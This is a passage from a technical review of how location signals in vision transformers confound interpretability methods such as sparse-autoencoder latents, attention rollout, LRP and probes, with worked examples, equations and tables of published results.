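A map averaged over photographs could show bands because of scene layout, so Mannes and colleagues also shuffled the patches. In their examples, which include cockatoos, a golf cart and a volcano, the bands stayed in place when the content moved. This is good evidence that the latents respond to location itself. The pattern is less clean in two of the latents they display. A row latent in the sharpness-aware model has a second band near the bottom of the image, and a column latent in DINO is weak and diffuse. Mannes and colleagues also zeroed the latents and swapped them between patches to test whether the network uses them.

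The same screen found nothing comparable in RoPE models. In APE models, the latents it kept had an average selectivity between 5.2 and 9.8, depending on the model and axis. In a Base-size RoPE classifier, the highest value for any latent across the five blocks tested was 3.4, and in DINOv3 at block 4 it was 1.8. They conclude that RoPE models don't contain such latents, but note that the SAE is less reliable there. Reconstructing the RoPE classifier's tokens with the SAE changed their spatial order by up to 0.214 in rank correlation, compared with about 0.06 in two APE models.

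### Latents that the measures miss

The selectivity ratio depends heavily on the width of the band. On a grid with 14 rows, a latent active on exactly one row scores 14, because that row's mean is 14 times the overall mean. A latent active on two rows scores 7, and one active on four scores 3.5. A latent that covers the top half scores only 2, even if location alone determines its activation. A latent whose activation rises steadily from one edge to the other also scores about 2.

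On this reading, the averages for APE models correspond to bands about one and a half to three rows wide. The RoPE classifier's maximum of 3.4 matches the score of a clean four-row band. DINOv3's 1.8 is close to the score of a smooth ramp across the whole image, so it isn't evidence that DINOv3 has no position-selective latents. The screen shows that these two RoPE models lack narrow bands at the blocks tested, but it doesn't rule out broad latents like the three that *Into the Rabbit Hull* found in DINOv2.

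Broad latents are at a disadvantage in APE models too. Suppose two latents have the same activation wherever they are active, but one covers a single row and the other covers half the grid. At a location both cover, the row latent's shortlist score is 0.93 and the half-grid latent's is 0.50. The final step keeps only the most selective latent at each location, so a broad latent that reaches the shortlist is still dropped if a narrow one is shortlisted there.

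*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses another measure, the mutual information between a patch's location and whether the latent is active there. Let q(p) be the share of images in which the latent is active at location p, and q its average over all locations. The measure is the mean over locations of

q(p) log [q(p)/q] + (1 − q(p)) log [(1 − q(p))/(1 − q)]

The paper counts a latent as a position detector if the result exceeds 0.05, and reports similar findings across a range of thresholds. The table below applies all three measures to idealised latents that respond only to location. The entropy column uses DINOv2's 16 by 16 grid, and the other two use a 14 by 14 grid. Mutual information is calculated with natural logarithms.

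| Where the latent is active | Footprint entropy (bits) | Row selectivity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, equally | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Everywhere, rising steadily from top to bottom | 7.8 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Top half | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Four rows | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.60 |
| Two rows | 5.0 | 7.0 | 0.41 |
| One row | 4.0 | 14.0 | 0.26 |
| One patch | 0 | 14.0 | 0.03 |

Mutual information is highest for the half-image latents that the selectivity ratio misses. It works poorly for rarely active latents because it cannot exceed the entropy of a latent's on–off pattern. A latent active on fewer than about 0.9% of patches cannot reach the threshold, and even a perfect detector for a single patch position falls just short.

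The steady ramp is hard to detect with any of the three measures. Its entropy is only 0.2 bits below the maximum, its selectivity is similar to that of an ordinary latent, and its mutual information is zero because that measure depends only on whether the latent is active, not on how strongly. Such latents are plausible, since Pawlowsky and colleagues found individual channels in DINOv2 that form smooth ramps across the image.

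A fairer measure is the share of a latent's variance that location explains, calculated as the variance of its average map divided by its total variance. Any latent that depends only on location scores 1, whether its activation is confined to one patch, fills half the grid or rises gradually across it. In photographs, a latent that responds to sky itself would also score above zero because sky is usually near the top, so an intermediate score would still need a follow-up test.

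### Location inside content latents

Some of the location signal ends up in latents that also respond to content. The direction that minimises squared error for a latent is a weighted average of what the other latents leave unexplained on the tokens where it is active. If a latent is active on sky, and sky is mostly in the top rows, its direction will include some of the average a(p) for those rows unless other latents already supply it. The SAE can then reconstruct part of the location signal without using another of the k active latents allowed per token, which matters most when k is small.

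The encoder can learn to use location in a similar way. If a patch's location makes sky more likely, an encoder that gives some weight to location will predict sky slightly better on typical photographs. The resulting latent would respond to sky anywhere, but more readily near the top. It would not count as position-selective on any of the measures above, and the name "sky" would be mostly right.

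Some latents seem to depend on both position and content. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses gradients to estimate how strongly latents in one layer drive those in the next. In one example, a latent for the bottom of the image and a latent for objects combine into one for background at the bottom of the image. Labeling this latent only "positional" or only "background" would leave out part of what it responds to.

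### How a location latent gets a concept's name

Lim and colleagues interpret each latent through a set of reference images. They choose these by averaging the latent's activation over all patches of each image and keeping the images with the highest averages. Averaging removes exactly the information that would reveal a position-selective latent. If z(x, p) is the activation and z̄(p) its mean over images at location p, the average for image x is

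mean of z̄(p) + mean of [z(x, p) − z̄(p)]

with both means taken over locations. The first term is the same for every image, so only the second can affect the ranking. However small the latent's response to content is, it alone decides which images appear at the top.

For example, suppose a latent is inactive in the bottom half of every image and has activation 1 + 0.05s in the top half, where s measures how bright the image is and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across images. Location accounts for 99.5% of the variance in this latent's activation. But the ranking of images depends entirely on brightness, so the reference images will all be very bright. An overlay of the activations will highlight the top half of each one, and an analyst could reasonably name the latent "bright sky". That name describes the images correctly but omits the latent's much stronger dependence on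 location.

Summary statistics can also make position-selective latents hard to recognize. Lim and colleagues compute a latent's frequency as the share of images in which it is active at all, and interpret a high value as a sign of either a common concept or noise. Location is a third possible explanation, because a latent for a fixed location is active in every image and scores 100%, even if it covers only one of the 196 patches. Lim and colleagues also measure how many different class labels occur among a latent's reference images, and among interpretable latents they associate a wide mix with a shared style. The reference images of a position-selective latent would often have a wide mix too.

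In Stevens and colleagues' software, the user highlights patches of interest. The software sums each latent's activation over those patches and shows images that strongly activate the latents with the largest totals. Summing favours latents that are active across the whole region. If a user highlights ten patches of sky, a location latent with activation 1 on each has a total of 10, while a content latent with activation 4 on two of them has a total of 8. The location latent would come first, with example images that seem to explain it.

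Looking at patches instead of whole images can help identify position-selective latents. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also shows annotators the most active patches, because many early latents are active on only one or a few patches and are hard to interpret from the whole image. Patches from a position-selective latent in an early layer would look unrelated, which is a useful warning. Lim and colleagues found that the top latents at layer 2 of CLIP were harder to interpret than those in deeper layers. Some of them may have been position-selective, since other studies find most of the narrow bands there, but they did not test this. When scene layout is strong, however, patches from one location look alike, and a cropped patch does not show where it came from. Showing the grid coordinates next to each crop would make the pattern easy to spot.

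Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, criticise labelling latents by their top activations for a different reason. Attention moves information between patches, so the patch where a latent is active may not contain what activates it. They use attribution to trace each activation back to the input patches that drive it. They reviewed the first 100 latents in each layer of a large CLIP model, and at layer 22 about 14% were most active on patches other than the ones that drove them. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports an extreme case in DINOv2, where "Elsewhere" latents are active everywhere except on the object they depend on.

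This method corrects errors about which part of the image matters, but it assumes that some part does. The positional encoding activates a latent that responds only to location, and an attribution over image patches doesn't include that encoding. Han and colleagues check their attributions by starting from a blank image and adding patches in order of importance to see how fast the activation recovers. A purely positional latent should already be active on the blank image. Recording that starting value would be an easy test for location, although they don't use it that way.

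### Position checks in the published studies

The studies differ a good deal in whether they looked for location at all.

| Study | Models | Check for location |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | CLIP | None described |
| Stevens and colleagues | CLIP, DINOv2 | None described |
| Han and colleagues | CLIP | None described |
| *Residual replacement model* | Supervised ViT, DINOv2, CLIP | Mutual information and a "positional" label, on intact photographs |
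| *Into the Rabbit Hull* | DINOv2 | Footprint entropy, on intact photographs |
| Mannes and colleagues | Four APE and two RoPE models | Row and column selectivity, with patch shuffling |

A missing check matters more for some models than for others. Lim and colleagues worked mostly on layer 11 of a Base-size CLIP model. Pawlowsky and colleagues could barely read location from the output of such a model, so few of the latents at layer 11 are likely to be position-selective. Position-selective latents are more likely among those Stevens and colleagues took from layer 11 of DINOv2, since the small version of DINOv2 scored high on the same test.

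Stevens and colleagues tested some of the names they gave to latents by suppressing a latent and observing the effect on a segmentation model. When they suppressed a "sand" latent on every patch of a beach scene, the predictions for the sandy patches changed to ground and water, and those for the other patches hardly changed. Suppressing a latent that encoded only the bottom of the image should have affected everything in the bottom rows, so the result supports the name to the extent that those rows also contained things other than sand. The experiment was not designed to compare sand with other content at the same location, and they did not test most of the latents in the dictionary this way.

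The two studies that screened intact photographs cannot distinguish a positional signal from scene layout. This matters more for broad latents in late layers, where "bottom of the image" and "ground" produce similar maps, than for single rows and columns in early layers, because few objects fill exactly one row of patches across many photographs. Shuffling separates the two explanations at block 2, where Mannes and colleagues applied it and tokens still depend mostly on their own patch. In late layers, shuffling also disrupts the objects that content latents respond to, so a latent that stops firing could have been responding to either position or scene layout.

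## How does location distort saliency and attribution maps?

Position affects rollout through the attention weights, some gradient-based maps through the patch tokens, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) through the positional embeddings. Location also distorts the tests used to rank these methods, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. A map that highlights the middle of every image succeeds on about half of the images in a standard ImageNet localization test.

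### Attention rollout

Let A_b be the matrix of attention weights in block b, averaged over heads, so that row i holds the weights that token i gives to all tokens. As Chefer, Gur and Wolf explain in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), rollout adds the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection, which carries each token forward unchanged. It then multiplies the results across all B blocks:

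Â_b = I + A_b

rollout = Â_B · … · Â₂ · Â₁

Rollout uses the class token's row of the product as its map. Suppose the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.5 in the last block, and patch 1 gives patch 2 a weight of 0.4 in the block before. This route adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to patch 2's score, and rollout sums over all such routes.

Rollout uses only the attention weights. Chefer and colleagues point out that it therefore produces the same map for every class and cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. It also ignores the value vectors, so a patch can score highly while passing on almost nothing.

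Position affects attention weights through the queries and keys in both APE and RoPE models. If the class token's query matched keys from the centre of the grid regardless of content, attention rollout would highlight the centre of every image.

### Content and position inside an attention weight

Before scaling and the softmax, the attention score between a query at location p and a key at location q is

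f(x, p)ᵀ W f(x, q)

where W combines the learned query and key matrices. Substituting m + a + c for each token gives nine terms. One multiplies content by content, one multiplies position by position, and two multiply content by position. The other five involve the mean m. A score of 4 could come entirely from the first term or entirely from the second, and the resulting attention weight would be the same.

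*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* measures the size of these interactions in a supervised ViT and in DINOv2. It uses singular value decomposition to split each head's W into 64 modes, each pairing one query direction with one key direction. It then projects the mean, positional and content parts of the tokens onto these directions and defines an interaction's energy as the squared size of the resulting product. In both models, content–content interactions have the most energy, followed by content–position interactions, and the two together account for most of the total. Content–position interactions have more energy in DINOv2 than in the supervised model at every layer.

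These totals hide large differences between heads. Most modes mainly capture one type of interaction, and whole heads specialise too. DINOv2 has position–position modes as late as block 9, which form patterns such as left-to-right sweeps regardless of the image. An attention map from one head can therefore be largely positional even though content dominates the layer.

Content–position interactions are perhaps the easiest to misread. A patch showing an animal's head might attend to patches lower in the image, regardless of their content. The map would then highlight a patch of grass because of its location, and an analyst might conclude that the model relies on grass.

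The energy split doesn't directly give the positional share of a rollout map. For a fixed query, any term that is the same for all keys cancels in the softmax, so the terms with m on the key side drop out even though they count toward the energy. The energy totals also cover interactions across the whole grid, whereas the final step of rollout uses only the class token's row. Estimating the positional part from photographs tends to overstate the role of position, which makes the finding that content dominates more credible.

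### Gradient-based maps

The gradient of a class score with respect to an input measures how much the score would change if the input changed slightly. The simplest maps multiply each input by its gradient. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, often a blank image, to the real input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. Grad-CAM combines the gradients and activations of a deep layer. Chefer and colleagues observe that most gradient methods give similar maps for different classes in practice, while Grad-CAM's maps are class-specific but coarse.

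The role of position depends on what the method treats as the input. If the inputs are pixels, the positional embedding is a constant and receives no score of its own, although it still influences the gradients. If the inputs are patch tokens, each score includes the token's positional part. The effect is easy to see in a classifier that averages the final patch tokens and applies a linear layer. If w is the weight vector for a class, the patch at location p contributes, up to a constant factor,

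w · f(x, p) = w · m + w · a(p) + w · c(x, p)

The term w · a(p) is the same in every image, so every map for that class contains the same pattern. Suppose this term is 2 at the centre and 0 in the corners, while w · c(x, p) has a standard deviation of 1 across images. A central patch with average content then outscores a corner patch whose content is 1.5 standard deviations above average. The pattern should be weak in most supervised classifiers, whose final tokens hold little location information, and stronger in linear classifiers trained on DINOv2 or DINOv3 features.

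Integrated gradients gives positional embeddings an attribution score of zero because they are the same in the real image and the blank reference image. The attribution scores add up to the real image's class score minus the blank image's. Any effect that position has by itself is part of the blank image's class score, so it doesn't appear in the map.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the class score, which it calls relevance, and passes it backward through the network one layer at a time. If input j contributes xⱼwⱼᵢ to output i, the basic rule gives it a proportional share of that output's relevance Rᵢ:

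Rⱼ = Σᵢ [xⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖᵢ] Rᵢ

For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output with relevance 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

The basic rule fails to conserve relevance in attention layers because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the image. Chefer and colleagues restore conservation with a normalisation step. They multiply the relevance of each attention weight by that weight's gradient, keep the positive values, average over heads and combine the blocks as in rollout. The result is specific to a class, but it still scores patches through attention weights, so a positional match can raise a patch's score.

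A later method, AttnLRP, sends relevance back to the input. In an APE model, that input is the sum of a patch's content embedding E and its positional embedding P. Existing LRP methods display only E's share of the relevance. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that this is a mistake, because P's share is left out of the map and the displayed scores no longer add up to the class score. In DeiT, a family of image classifiers with APE, P's share of the total relevance was 16.75% in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base.

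Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a pair of content and position. For APE, it applies the standard rule for a sum to every channel. If z = E + P and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, then

R(P) = P · R(z) / (E + P + ε)

RoPE rotates queries and keys rather than adding a vector to the tokens, so the method assigns relevance to the rotations. In each layer, a patch's rotation receives half the relevance of its rotated query and half that of its rotated key. A patch's final score is the sum of its positive content relevance and its positive positional relevance over all channels and layers.

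The final map keeps only positive values, which weakens the argument from conservation. Suppose a channel has a content component E = 3, a positional component P = −2 and a relevance of 1. The rule assigns 3 to content and −2 to position, which add up to 1, but the map keeps only the 3. The map can therefore fail to add up to the class score even after the method restores the positional part.

### Where adding position helps and where it hurts

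Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP on ImageNet by masking 10% to 90% of an image's pixels and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. In the negative test, they masked the least relevant pixels first, so accuracy should stay high if the map is good. In the positive test, they masked the most relevant pixels first, so accuracy should fall quickly if the map is good. They computed each map for either the predicted class or the correct class, which they call the target.

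| DeiT size and class | Negative, AttnLRP | Negative, PA-LRP | Positive, AttnLRP | Positive, PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, predicted | 52.2 | 55.0 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Base, target | 47.5 | 50.2 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Small, predicted | 50.7 | 53.5 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Small, target | 45.1 | 47.9 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Tiny, predicted | 43.8 | 50.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Tiny, target | 37.5 | 42.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

In the negative test, where higher is better, PA-LRP does better in all six comparisons, by 2.7 to 6.3 points. In the positive test, where lower is better, it does worse in three of the six, by 0.7 to 1.2 points. Those three are the target class in Base and both classes in Tiny.

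This pattern fits the maps' appearance, since Bakish and colleagues report that positional relevance spreads over the whole object, while AttnLRP concentrates on a few patches. A map that covers the whole object helps keep it intact when the least relevant pixels are removed first. The positive test scores a map on how well it identifies the few patches the classifier needs most, and spreading relevance more widely doesn't necessarily help.

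PA-LRP raised the maps' mean overlap with hand-drawn object outlines from 50.1 to 51.4 in Base, from 50.0 to 51.7 in Small and from 52.9 to 55.9 in Tiny.

### Is positional relevance evidence or contamination?

An analyst who wants a map of content has good reason to leave out positional relevance. Bakish and colleagues expect positional relevance to be larger for objects that usually appear in particular settings, such as boats on water or airplanes in the sky (the scene-layout correlation). If a classifier scores "airplane" higher partly because something is high in the frame, PA-LRP adds that positional contribution to the patch's score. A reader would probably attribute the whole score to what the patch shows.

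The same problem affects their evidence that positional relevance is meaningful on its own. In their examples, a map of positional relevance alone follows the bodies of a snake, a bird and a shark. But the rule for APE computes positional relevance, R(P), as a share of R(z), the relevance of the whole token at that patch, so tokens with high relevance will tend to have high positional relevance too. The map could therefore trace the snake even if the positional embeddings contain no information about its shape.

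They also describe a two-token toy model that makes its prediction using only ALiBi, the distance penalty on attention scores. Its query, key and value weights are all zero, and its output comes from a fixed bias. Standard LRP gives both tokens a relevance of zero, which they consider unfaithful. But changing either token would leave the output the same, so zero is the correct score for the tokens' content. It is wrong only if the map is supposed to include the effect of position.

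A map of content relevance shows how much a patch's visual content contributed to the score. A map from PA-LRP also includes the contribution of the patch's position, so it is the right one for understanding everything that the classifier uses. The content map is better for checking whether the classifier recognised an object by its appearance. PA-LRP computes both parts, so displaying them side by side would avoid ambiguity about what the relevance includes. Position would still affect the content map, because it influences how attention distributes relevance among the patches.

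### Measuring reliance on position

Sometimes location is legitimate evidence. In SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the label is the digit in the middle of the image. Other digits often appear beside it, so a classifier has to use position to choose the right one.

Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, propose Position-SHAP to measure this reliance. It builds on Kernel SHAP, which replaces many different subsets of the inputs with typical background values, records how the output changes and fits a linear model to estimate each input's effect. Normally this cannot work for a positional embedding, because the embedding is the same for every image and so equals its own background value. Position-SHAP gets around this by shuffling the embeddings across the grid. If φ_P is the estimated effect of the embeddings and φ_I that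 of the image, then

Position-SHAP = φ_P / (φ_P + φ_I)

A value of 0.3 means that position accounts for 30% of the combined effect, provided both effects have the same sign. The signs can differ because SHAP values can be negative.

To test Position-SHAP, Bruintjes and van Gemert placed small images in the corners of a larger frame. Some classes always appeared in the same corner, while others appeared in a random one. Position-SHAP was significantly higher for the fixed-corner classes. They then trained classifiers on five ordinary datasets. Position-SHAP was low for EuroSAT, which contains satellite images in which the camera's position is arbitrary, and high for SVHN. It was medium to high for three sets of everyday photographs, including a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Removing the positional embeddings improved accuracy on EuroSAT and reduced it sharply on SVHN.

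In a later test, they adjusted several training settings at once to match how much each dataset relies on position. Accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.4% on EuroSAT and from 90.9% to 94.8% on SVHN, but fell from 79.1% to 72.4% on the ImageNet subset. The measure therefore seems more useful for clear-cut cases than for photographs with a moderate centre bias.

Position-SHAP also mixes the effect of absolute location with the effect of relative position. Shuffling the embeddings hides both where a patch is in the image and which patches are its neighbours. A classifier that relies on an eye being next to a beak would score high even if the bird's location in the image had no effect on its output. The result is one number per image, so it can show that a classifier relies on position but not which patches are affected.

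### Why centred objects flatter a map

*Corner Cases* (2025) reports that the main object is at the centre in most ImageNet images. A map that favours the centre will therefore overlap with many objects by default, which raises its score on localization tests.

The standard test draws a box around the highest-scoring region of a map and counts a success if its overlap with a hand-drawn box is high enough, usually at least 0.5. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a map always produces a centred box 80% as wide and as tall as the image, an object 70% as wide and as tall as the image can sit against the left edge, centred vertically, and the overlap is still 0.59. The map would pass without any information about the image.

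Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* by comparing class activation mapping (CAM) with a baseline that places a smooth bump in the middle of every image. CAM scores regions using a classifier's activations just before its final averaging step. The table gives CAM's average over three convolutional networks. CUB is a set of bird photographs. The OpenImages scores measure pixel-level precision instead of the share of successful boxes.

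| Dataset | Fixed centre map | CAM | Share of the gap to 100 that CAM closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.5 | 63.5 | 23% |
| CUB | 59.7 | 68.8 | 23% |
| OpenImages | 45.8 | 59.1 | 25% |

CAM's score of 63.5% on ImageNet is weaker evidence that it finds objects than it seems, because the centre map, which ignores both the image and the network, scores only 11 points lower. Five later methods that Choe and colleagues tested barely improved on CAM. On CUB, 66% of the models they trained with random settings did worse than the centre map. These networks weren't transformers, so the CAM scores may not carry over to transformers, but the centre baseline does because it doesn't depend on a network.

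Masking tests, which don't use hand-drawn boxes, have the same weakness. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on VideoMamba, a video classifier that scans its tokens in sequence and isn't a transformer. The test adds or removes regions in order of attribution, highest first, and compares how fast the class score rises with how fast it falls. On Something-Something V2, a dataset of hand movements, a fixed centre map scored 0.101, random maps scored −0.031, and Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored 0.281. On COIN, a set of instructional videos, the centre map scored only 0.009, against 0.209 for Layer-CAM. How much a test favours the centre therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

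PA-LRP adds positional relevance, which improved the overlap with objects by 1.3 to 3.1 points and the negative masking results by somewhat more. Any change that moved relevance from the edges of the image toward the middle would probably improve both. The tests compared PA-LRP only with AttnLRP. Adding a comparison with AttnLRP combined with a fixed centre map would show how much of the gain comes from general centring.

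One remedy is to change the test images. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) combines several images into an n by n grid and measures the share of positive attribution inside the target cell. The shares of any map add up to 1 over the cells, so if each cell is the target equally often, a fixed map averages exactly 1/n², or 25% for a two-by-two grid. However, the grid places small objects in unusual positions, so a vision transformer may behave differently than it does on ordinary photographs. Eye-movement researchers handle the same bias by taking negative examples from where people looked in other images, as *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) describes.

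An attribution method can also give certain positions higher scores because of the network's design. VideoMamba's backward scan reads the first frame of a video just before the position the classifier uses. In Trędowicz and colleagues' tests on 300 videos of human actions, Layer-CAM gave its highest score to the first frame in 86.7% of cases, compared with 6.2% expected by chance. The first frame is unlikely to have been the most informative one that often.

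### When a latent is active away from its cause

Maps of SAE latents can also mislead when a latent is active away from its cause, as with the "Elsewhere" latents in DINOv2. *Into the Rabbit Hull* ranks latents by their contribution to a linear ImageNet classifier. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three latents is active on most of the image but not on the animal.

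To find the cause, the study masks parts of the image and records which ones the latent depends on. Masking the animal removes the activation, even though the latent was active only on the surroundings. An analyst who saw only the activation map would probably conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them. *Into the Rabbit Hull* warns about this mistake and interprets the latent as a kind of negation, meaning that the object is in the image but not at this patch.

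Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Attention spreads information about the animal to the background tokens, and the SAE keeps only about eight latents per token. On the animal itself, latents for ears or fur may fill those places, leaving the more general latent active only on the surroundings.

Elsewhere latents are also easy to confuse with position-selective ones. Most objects are near the centre, so an Elsewhere latent's average activation could look like a frame around the edge of the image. A latent that responds only to the edge would have a similar average. Masking the object distinguishes them, because only the edge latent would stay active.

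Han and colleagues used AttnLRP for attribution and found less extreme cases in CLIP. A latent they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the patches that caused the activation showed spilled pills, and the latent also needed a frowning face in the image. In their blank-image test, the patches chosen by attribution restored latents' activations faster than the patches where those latents were most active. Before the ninth layer, the only mismatches they found were latents active on the class token.

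Their maps leave out the positional embeddings. Applying Bakish and colleagues' rule to a latent instead of a class score could give an estimate of how much of the latent's activation comes from those embeddings.

### High-norm tokens are a different artifact

Bright spots in the background of a map can also come from high-norm tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a small share of patch tokens in large models such as DINOv2 have much larger norms than the rest. These tokens mostly appear in uniform background areas, and the network seems to use them to store information about the whole image. They can attract a lot of attention, which makes them show up as isolated spots in attention maps. Training the model with registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch, gives it another place to store this information, and the spots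 largely disappear.

A positional artifact appears in the same place in every image, while the locations of high-norm tokens depend on where the image is uniform. Averaging the maps of many unrelated images therefore blurs the high-norm spots and preserves the positional pattern, along with any pattern that comes from typical scene layout.

Registers do not remove the positional component. DINOv3 has registers and still has a strong location signal. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports latents for the left, right and bottom of the image in a DINOv2 model that also has registers. A map from a model with registers can therefore look clean and still contain a positional pattern.

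## When do probes, clusters and similarity scores measure location instead of content?

A probe can use a patch's location instead of its content whenever the label it predicts varies with location, as depth, ground and sky do in most photographs. Clusters and similarity scores use no labels, so they reflect location when it accounts for much of the variation between tokens. This is a bigger problem in uniform images such as micrographs than in photographs of distinct objects.

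### Labels that follow the grid

Depth is a good example of how far coordinates alone can go. Suppose a camera looks straight ahead over flat ground from a height h. A point on the ground that appears v pixels below the horizon lies at distance

Z = F · h / v

where F is the focal length in pixels. With h = 1.5 metres and F = 700, the ground is 21 metres away at 50 pixels below the horizon and about 5 metres away at 200. A probe that knows the row can therefore predict the depth of every patch of ground without recognising ground. It needs content only for objects that rise above the ground, or when the camera tilts.

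A position-only baseline, which receives coordinates and no image content, measures how well position alone predicts the target. *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus, 2014) compares a convolutional network with such a baseline, which predicts the average of all training depth maps for every test image. The table gives the percentage of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. NYU Depth contains indoor scenes, and KITTI contains views from a moving car. Make3D is an earlier system that predicts depth from image features.

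| Dataset | Mean depth map | Make3D | Eigen and colleagues | Share of the gap to 100 that their network closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Depth | 41.8 | 44.7 | 61.1 | 33% |
| KITTI | 55.6 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 31% |

On KITTI, the mean map is right for more than half the pixels, though it doesn't use the image. Make3D beats it by only a few points on both KITTI and NYU Depth. On a measure that ignores the overall scale of depth in an image, the mean map has a lower error than Make3D on NYU Depth (0.304 against 0.325). Eigen and colleagues attribute Make3D's poor results on NYU Depth to its assumption that the ground plane is horizontally aligned, which is often false indoors.

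The mean map depends only on the dataset, so it would serve equally well as a baseline for probes on vision transformers. *Franca* (Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues, 2025) tests frozen transformers on NYU Depth, including its own model of the same name, and reports scale-invariant errors from 0.23 to 0.56 without a position-only baseline. The mean map's error of 0.304 would beat several of these models. The two teams may calculate the error differently, so the comparison is rough, but it illustrates why a depth score is hard to interpret without the baseline.

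Class labels in street scenes depend on the row almost as closely. *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky* reports that the entropy of a pixel's class is 1.84 over the whole image, and falls to 1.26 on average given whether the pixel is in the upper, middle or lower third. From the same figures, guessing the most common class in each third (building, road and road) would be right for about 55% of pixels, compared with 37% for guessing road everywhere. A position-only baseline that used every row and column would probably do better.

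The advantage varies across the image. Entropy is only 0.51 in the lower third, which is mostly road, but 2.04 in the middle third, where cars, pavements and buildings mix. The middle third is the main region where a segmentation probe has to use content, so its accuracy there is more informative than its accuracy over the whole image.

### Spatial relations

Probes for spatial relations are an extreme case, because coordinates can define the label. Suppose a probe receives the tokens of two patches, one on a cup and one on a plate, and predicts whether the cup is to the left of the plate. If some direction w reads a patch's column from its token, then the sign of

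w · f(x, p) − w · f(x, q)

gives the right answer for every pair, whatever the two patches show. The probe's accuracy confirms that the tokens encode columns. It doesn't establish that the network represents a relation between the cup and the plate.

On flat ground, nearer objects touch the floor lower in the picture, so comparing the rows of two objects predicts "in front of" and "behind" well. "On top of" also correlates strongly with the row. For all these relations, a probe that receives only the two pairs of coordinates should be run first, and the result of a probe on the tokens means little unless it exceeds that baseline.

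### Why control tasks miss the problem

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for probes on language models. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Low selectivity suggests that the probe is powerful enough to learn almost anything, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

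Pawlowsky and colleagues ran a similar check by training their coordinate probes to predict random noise instead of coordinates. The probes fitted the noise poorly for all the models tested this way, including DINOv2 and DINOv3. The probes' high scores on coordinates therefore reflect location information in the tokens rather than the flexibility of the probe.

The control task with random labels doesn't detect a sky probe that reads location. Suppose 90% of patches in the top half of the grid show sky and 10% of those in the bottom half do. A probe that reads only the row and answers "sky" only for the top half is right 90% of the time. With random labels split evenly between two classes, it is right about 50% of the time on new patches, so its selectivity is 40 points. A probe that recognises sky by its appearance with 90% accuracy would have the same selectivity. The control task measures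 what a probe can learn by itself, but a location-reading probe relies on information in the tokens that is about position, not sky.

A control task could use locations in place of words, by giving each grid cell a random label that stays the same in every image. A high score would mean that the probe can identify cells. A low score would not rule out reliance on location, because a probe needs the exact cell to predict a random label but only the approximate row to predict sky. DINOv2's deepest layers keep a patch's approximate region but lose its exact cell, so a probe trained on them could score low on the control task while a sky probe still relied on location. Labels that vary smoothly over the grid would make a better test.

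In the sky example, a position-only baseline scores 90%, so location alone could explain most of a probe's accuracy. But the baseline doesn't show how much the probe uses location. A probe with 95% accuracy might rely mostly on location and a little on content, or only on content. Separating these cases requires comparing patches at the same location in different images.

### Accidental and lasting correlations

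Location can also mislead a probe when the label is unrelated to location. If only a few patches are labelled, the classes may happen to lie in different parts of the image. If a user labels three patches of each of two materials at random places, there is a 10% chance (2 in 20) that all the patches of one material are to the left of all the patches of the other. The patches could also separate vertically or by distance from the centre. With five patches of each material, the chance of a left–right split drops to 0.8% (2 in 252).

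Pawlowsky and colleagues measured how a classifier's performance on micrographs of nickel alloys changed as they added labels. They trained it on five images, starting with one short scribble per class in each, and tested it on 17 others. Its input combined DINOv2 tokens with standard image filters such as blurs and edge detectors. They scored it by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class. After the first round of scribbles, it scored 0.29 with DINOv2 tokens and 0.57 with tokens from their ALiBi version of the model, which carries little location information. As they added labels, the best scores rose to 0.69 with DINOv2 and 0.75 with the ALiBi version.

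Accidental correlations would produce this kind of narrowing gap. The ALiBi version had additional training, so location may not explain the whole difference. But that training only taught it to reproduce DINOv2's own tokens, so it is unlikely to have learned much more about alloys.

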